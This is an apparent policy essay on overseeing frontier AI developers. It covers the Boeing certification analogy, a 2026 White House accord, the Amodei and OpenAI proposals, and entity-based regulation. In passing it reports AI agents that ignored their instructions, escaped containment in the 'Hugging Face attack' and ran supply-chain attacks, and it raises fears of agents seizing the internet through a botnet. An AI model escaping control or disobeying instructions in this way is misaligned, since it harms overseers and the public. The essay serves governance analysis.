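Congress kept delegation but reduced the company's control over it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and to assign them safety advisers from its own staff. It also bans managers from interfering with their work and protects employees who report problems.

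The law also makes manufacturers disclose how certain systems work and how they can fail, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates some critical findings, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress thus returned to officials the parts of the assessment on which Boeing's account had been most misleading. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against employees who do delegated work for the FAA.

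### Where the comparison with AI holds

A developer that tests its own model and sends a summary to the government, as SB 53 allows, is the closest match to Boeing's arrangement. The people who know most about the model answer to managers who want to release it. An outside auditor or an evaluator from METR is more independent than Boeing's employees were, but an auditor who sees only what the company provides could miss a late change, as the FAA's engineers did.

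AI developers often make late changes. They can retrain a model, give it new tools or raise its token budget after the evaluators have finished. The EU Code's exception for models similar to earlier ones is especially vulnerable to the MCAS problem, because the developer has a reason to describe a significant change as a small one. A rule like the one in the 2020 Act would help. Developers would have to disclose any change that let a model do more without human approval, and evaluators would decide whether to test again.

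In both cases, information also failed to get through within an organisation. The FAA's test pilots knew something its certification engineers didn't, and OpenAI's security responders saw signs that its leaders failed to understand. Telling "the government" is therefore enough only if the report reaches someone who can interpret it and act.

### Where it fails

The FAA had far more authority than any AI regulator has, because Boeing couldn't deliver a 737 MAX to an airline until the agency certified it. Neither the EU nor the states require a certificate before an AI model goes on sale, so weak oversight of a private auditor could leave no official check before release.

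Aviation regulators also had agreed standards. Engineers could classify a failure as catastrophic and ask whether it was sufficiently unlikely per hour of flight. They misjudged MCAS partly because they assumed pilots would react faster than they did, but investigators could later identify that mistaken assumption. Nobody has a comparable number for how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon, and an AI auditor may have no accepted standard to apply.

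Failures are also harder to see in AI. A plane crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, and an independent agency investigates. If someone uses a model to write an attack on a hospital's computers, the hospital may never find out which model was used. Regulators grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months while Boeing repaired it. They could similarly suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not an open-weight one.

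## Coordinating the largest developers: the White House accord and the calls to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, some people who build frontier models asked for limits on how fast the industry improves them. President Trump refused to slow development, but he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on how each company should police itself. By November, the two leading developers had also published plans for common rules.

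### The letter, the essay and the replies

After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, writes in Townhall that the signatories warned against racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

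Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally prone to ignoring its instructions, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

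Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training models. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

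Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would adopt inside evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

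Trump rejected the idea because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also argued that companies would be safer if they used most of their computing power to serve people and less for self-improvement.

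Thayer wants to turn Zuckerberg's suggestion into a commitment by every frontier developer to devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users. He cites an estimate that they now devote less than 40%. He presents this as an alternative to stalling AI development, but it would leave at most 25% for research and training, down from over 60% now. Unless developers bought much more computing power, his plan might slow them down more than Amodei's would.

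Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set an example of doing so safely, which also pushes its rivals to race. Zvi believes that even the best company's precautions are inadequate. If so, getting the others to copy them does too little good to justify the extra speed.

### What six companies signed

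On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to put in place:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
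- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

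The first layer covers models during training, so it would apply to research models that the EU's AI Act might not cover, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The second and fourth layers address what went wrong at OpenAI that summer, when staff saw warnings that the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand.

Under the accord's four layers, reports go to a company's own board and not to officials or rivals, so nothing in the accord would let one company learn from another's accident before the public does. The accord also sets no limit on capability or speed. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so six companies could satisfy it with audits that nobody can compare.

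Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg praised it in a post, saying it should give people more confidence that each developer's technology would work as intended (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

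The accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year and never see a record of computing use. Supporters sometimes credit it with more. Thayer, for example, writes that the companies agreed to embed evaluators in their offices, and he relies on those evaluators to check how companies would use their computing power under his own plan.

### What has happened since

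Anthropic has taken the most specific known step. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

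METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, has the lowest, and evaluators at that level need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak.

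METR's arrangement goes well beyond the accord, which doesn't promise auditors a desk at the company or the right to publish. Anthropic had committed to the arrangement before the accord existed, so the accord probably didn't cause it. The team is also small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that keeping up with the paperwork would take most of their time. He would still rather have the team there than not.

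The four layers have no deadlines. Companies also don't have to publish anything about them, so outsiders would have trouble telling, for example, when a company appointed its board committee.

The government's role is vaguer. At the time of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The accord does not give such a body the right to see an audit or to tell a company what to fix.

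In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. The accord covers part of the assessment and evaluation requirements but sets no speed limits.

### OpenAI's thresholds and what perplexity measures

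In November, OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safety techniques improve. A developer could pass each capability threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

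Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records, for each token, the probability that the model had assigned to the token that actually came next. If the passage has N tokens and those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

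The measure is cheap, needs no expert to mark the answers, and changes smoothly as models improve. Developers can also roughly predict it before they train a model, using "scaling laws" that relate a model's predictions to its size, data and computing power.

But perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a very poor measure of any particular danger. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test passage relates to hacking, and a new model doubles the probability it gives each of those tokens while predicting everything else as before. Its perplexity would fall from 4 to about 3.9997. Nobody would notice such a small change, although the model might have become much better at hacking. A general perplexity score would also barely show whether Moonshot had succeeded in making Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking.

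Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that come from how people train and use a model after it has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it can produce a better agent that is no better at predicting text. Larger token budgets raised models' scores in AISI's cyber tests, but extra computing during use doesn't change a model's perplexity on a fixed passage.

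Comparing different companies' models creates two further problems. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses, so testers would have to calculate the score per character. They would also need a passage that no developer has trained on. OpenAI has published its own perplexity over time as a step towards a shared measure, but a company's own figures can't solve either problem. A government institute could keep a secret set of passages and test every developer's models on them, which would take little money or staff.

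Perplexity would therefore work best as a trigger for closer examination, much as De Mooy would use training compute. OpenAI's phrase "alongside other evaluations" allows for this. Treating a model below the threshold as safe would be a mistake.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show "monitorability", meaning roughly that people can follow what the model is doing and notice when it misbehaves. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Monitorability is a sensible choice after the summer's incidents, when OpenAI's agents left a lot of evidence in their written reasoning. But OpenAI gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't say who would decide that a company had passed.

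### Regulating the company and not the model

OpenAI's thresholds and the EU's rules for systemic risk apply to models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies instead. Ball, who had defended CAISI earlier that year, wrote the paper before taking a job in the White House science office. Under their plan, a company would come under supervision once it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems.

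They argue in part that every known way of identifying dangerous models works badly. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Although o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

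Even counting the operations is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed training run that a company restarted halfway through. Companies would have a reason to choose the method that kept them under the threshold.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities. The public depends heavily on developers to look for these abilities.

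They also argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important technique, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Both could pass under a rule that only required each model to be examined separately.

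Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise continuously because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug once because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI products seem closer to bank products, since a developer can change a model's tools, filters or monitoring at any time.

The Hugging Face attack supports them. OpenAI's containment failed and its staff mishandled alerts, and the model mainly responsible was never for sale. Rules about released models would not have covered any of this. A supervisor of the company could have asked about the break-in of 5 July, which happened three days before the agents got out again.

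Regulation by spending also has gaps. A small company using a much cheaper method, or a foreign company beyond the reach of American law, could build a dangerous model without being supervised. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress direct CAISI to develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and keep it current. That definition would cover the cheaply built model, but only if someone had tested it. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since officials could use spending to decide which companies to supervise continuously and capability tests to decide which models need special precautions. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for something similar, accepting that a wider regime might include some requirements about a model's properties.

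### The argument for an overseer

Amodei, OpenAI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree on a good deal, and OpenAI's November proposal doesn't give the government a role, but parts of their proposals can be combined into an argument about what governments should do. Dangerous abilities appear first at a few companies, which can measure them best. None of these companies can slow down or reveal much on its own without losing ground to the others. Only a government can compel all of them, compare their results, and permit cooperation that competition law might forbid. Officials should therefore concentrate on overseeing and coordinating the largest developers and leave most of the testing to others.

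Each part of this argument is at least partly right, but none is as strong as its supporters need it to be.

### Followers limit how much time a slowdown can buy

The 2026 cases fit the claim that dangerous abilities appear first in a few companies' models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models led in hacking, and open-weight models reached similar levels months later, if at all. Having so few companies at the frontier also makes oversight practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the models using the most computing power cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules aimed at them automatically exempt small developers.

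If only the leading companies slow down, their followers can overtake them. Suppose the leaders would reach some dangerous ability in 12 months, and the best open-weight developers would reach it 6 months later. If the leaders halve their pace, they will take 24 months, and the open-weight developers will get there first, in 18. The slowdown will have delayed the ability by 6 months, and the first models to have it will be ones that nobody can withdraw. However long the leaders wait, they can't delay it by more than the followers' lag, which for open-weight models is between four and eight months by most estimates. Amodei's extra year or two is therefore impossible unless the followers also slow down.

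They might slow down somewhat without meaning to, because they would gain less from distilling the leaders' models if those models improved more slowly. Amodei would also slow them deliberately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions, which include restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

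It is hard to know how well this would work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that overseeing a few firms was easier when progress came from larger training runs, because regulators could see who was buying the chips and energy and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. As more progress comes from other methods, officials will have less warning about which company will reach the frontier next.

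This weakens the case for a long slowdown much more than it weakens the case for oversight. Officials who watch the leading developers closely will learn of a new ability several months before it spreads. Banks and hospitals can use that time even if nobody slows down.

### An overseer who can't test

Developers have the models, the computing power and the staff, and they can test throughout training. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the public's reliance on developers for information "may be disturbing", but they expect it to be necessary for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent auditors.

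An overseer that only reads developers' reports has to trust them. An official who had read OpenAI's reassuring system card for GPT-6 Astra without running any tests would have had no reason to expect the supply-chain attacks that AISI later reported. OpenAI could have reported its results honestly and still missed this behavior, because it had tested Astra on different work.

Supporters of oversight can reply that an overseer needs to check only a sample. Suppose a developer submits 50 test results and 10 of them badly understate what the model can do. Re-running 5 results at random gives the overseer about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones, and re-running 10 gives about a 92% chance. A developer that expects such checks, and a serious penalty for misleading officials, has a good reason to test properly.

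This is a good reply, but it concedes most of the point. The sample helps only if the overseer's testers can get as much out of a model as the developer's can, because a weak re-run would just confirm a weak result. It also can't reveal a danger that the developer never tested for, which was the problem with Astra. The government could run far fewer tests than developers do, but it would still need excellent testers, direct access to the models and the freedom to design its own tests. An institute like AISI could do this much more easily than CAISI could with its present budget.

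### Slowing down alone, and who writes the rules

OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and Meta had delayed a model too. So companies can slow down alone, at least for a while, but it seems less likely that they can do it for a year, or when no recent accident has frightened their staff.

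Voluntary promises have a poor record. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, has reviewed the companies' safety frameworks. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or found a way around them in the past two years.

Companies could try to agree among themselves, but competition law limits what they can agree to. American law normally treats an agreement between rivals to limit what they produce as a cartel, whatever their motives. Agreeing on a common method of testing is probably easy to defend, but agreeing to improve models more slowly is much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Thayer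 thinks the accord has removed any need for an antitrust exemption. He may be right about safety checks, but the accord doesn't limit pace, so an agreement to slow down would still carry the legal risk.

There are good reasons for that law. When competitors agree on rules with the government's approval, they tend to choose rules that they can meet and newcomers can't. The companies have done much of the drafting so far. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the full plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. Anthropic proposed its own framework that month, including mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

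Critics in China make the same charge about countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier.

How much a rule protects those two depends on its design. If every developer has to improve at the same reduced speed, today's leaders stay ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A fixed threshold narrows their lead, because they reach it first and have to stop to prove that their safeguards work while others catch up. In this respect, OpenAI's proposal is less self-serving than a general speed limit would be. But a threshold also favours whoever can most easily afford to produce the proof, and if the standard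 relies on a measure that suits one company's methods, its rivals will need longer to meet it.

One option is a self-regulatory organisation, which would draw on the companies' expertise by having the industry write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has overseen American brokers this way for years. An article from the Cato Institute cites FINRA as an example of how rules can keep pace with an industry, and says that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

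According to Lawfare, officials in the executive branch are considering such a body for AI. Its rules would have the force of law and bind every frontier developer. A company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article accepts that the organisation might be captured by the industry or produce stifling rules, but argues that careful design of its governance and its relationship with the agency can limit both dangers.

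This would be a clear improvement on the accord, which has no supervisor, appeals or penalties. But the supervising agency would have to know when the companies had written themselves an easy rule. It would need official testers for this, because without them it would depend on the companies to explain which rules were easy.

### The government as customer and rival power

Only a government can order a company to hand over its test results, exempt an agreement from competition law or negotiate with China. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. Even if a government has bad motives, it might be the only one available to do these things.

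The American government has mixed motives. It buys AI models for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it wants them quickly. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a national security memorandum that gave agencies 120 days to review and update how they buy AI, and called for the rapid adoption of advanced models from several vendors. An agency waiting for a new model to use against foreign networks will not want to hear that the model needs another three months of safety work. And a president who believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall has a reason to discount any finding that would slow American companies.

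A government can also use safety powers against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The Defense Department was in court with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, and outsiders cannot be sure that the two disputes were unrelated. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria has to guess what officials want, and it may find flattering them easier than improving its safeguards.

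Buying from several vendors reduces one of these dangers, because an agency that can switch to another model has less need to protect its favourite supplier. But agencies would still want every vendor's best model as soon as possible. Addressing that would require an overseer separate from the agencies that use the models, with published criteria and an obligation to explain its decisions. The United States already separates these jobs for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants, and the Energy Department looks after the warheads.

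Trump went in the opposite direction when he chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees some of the people with the most use for a powerful hacking model, and they may also understand better than anyone what a foreign government would do with one. This makes him a natural person to warn the president about a new capability, but a poor judge of whether an American company should wait before building the next model.
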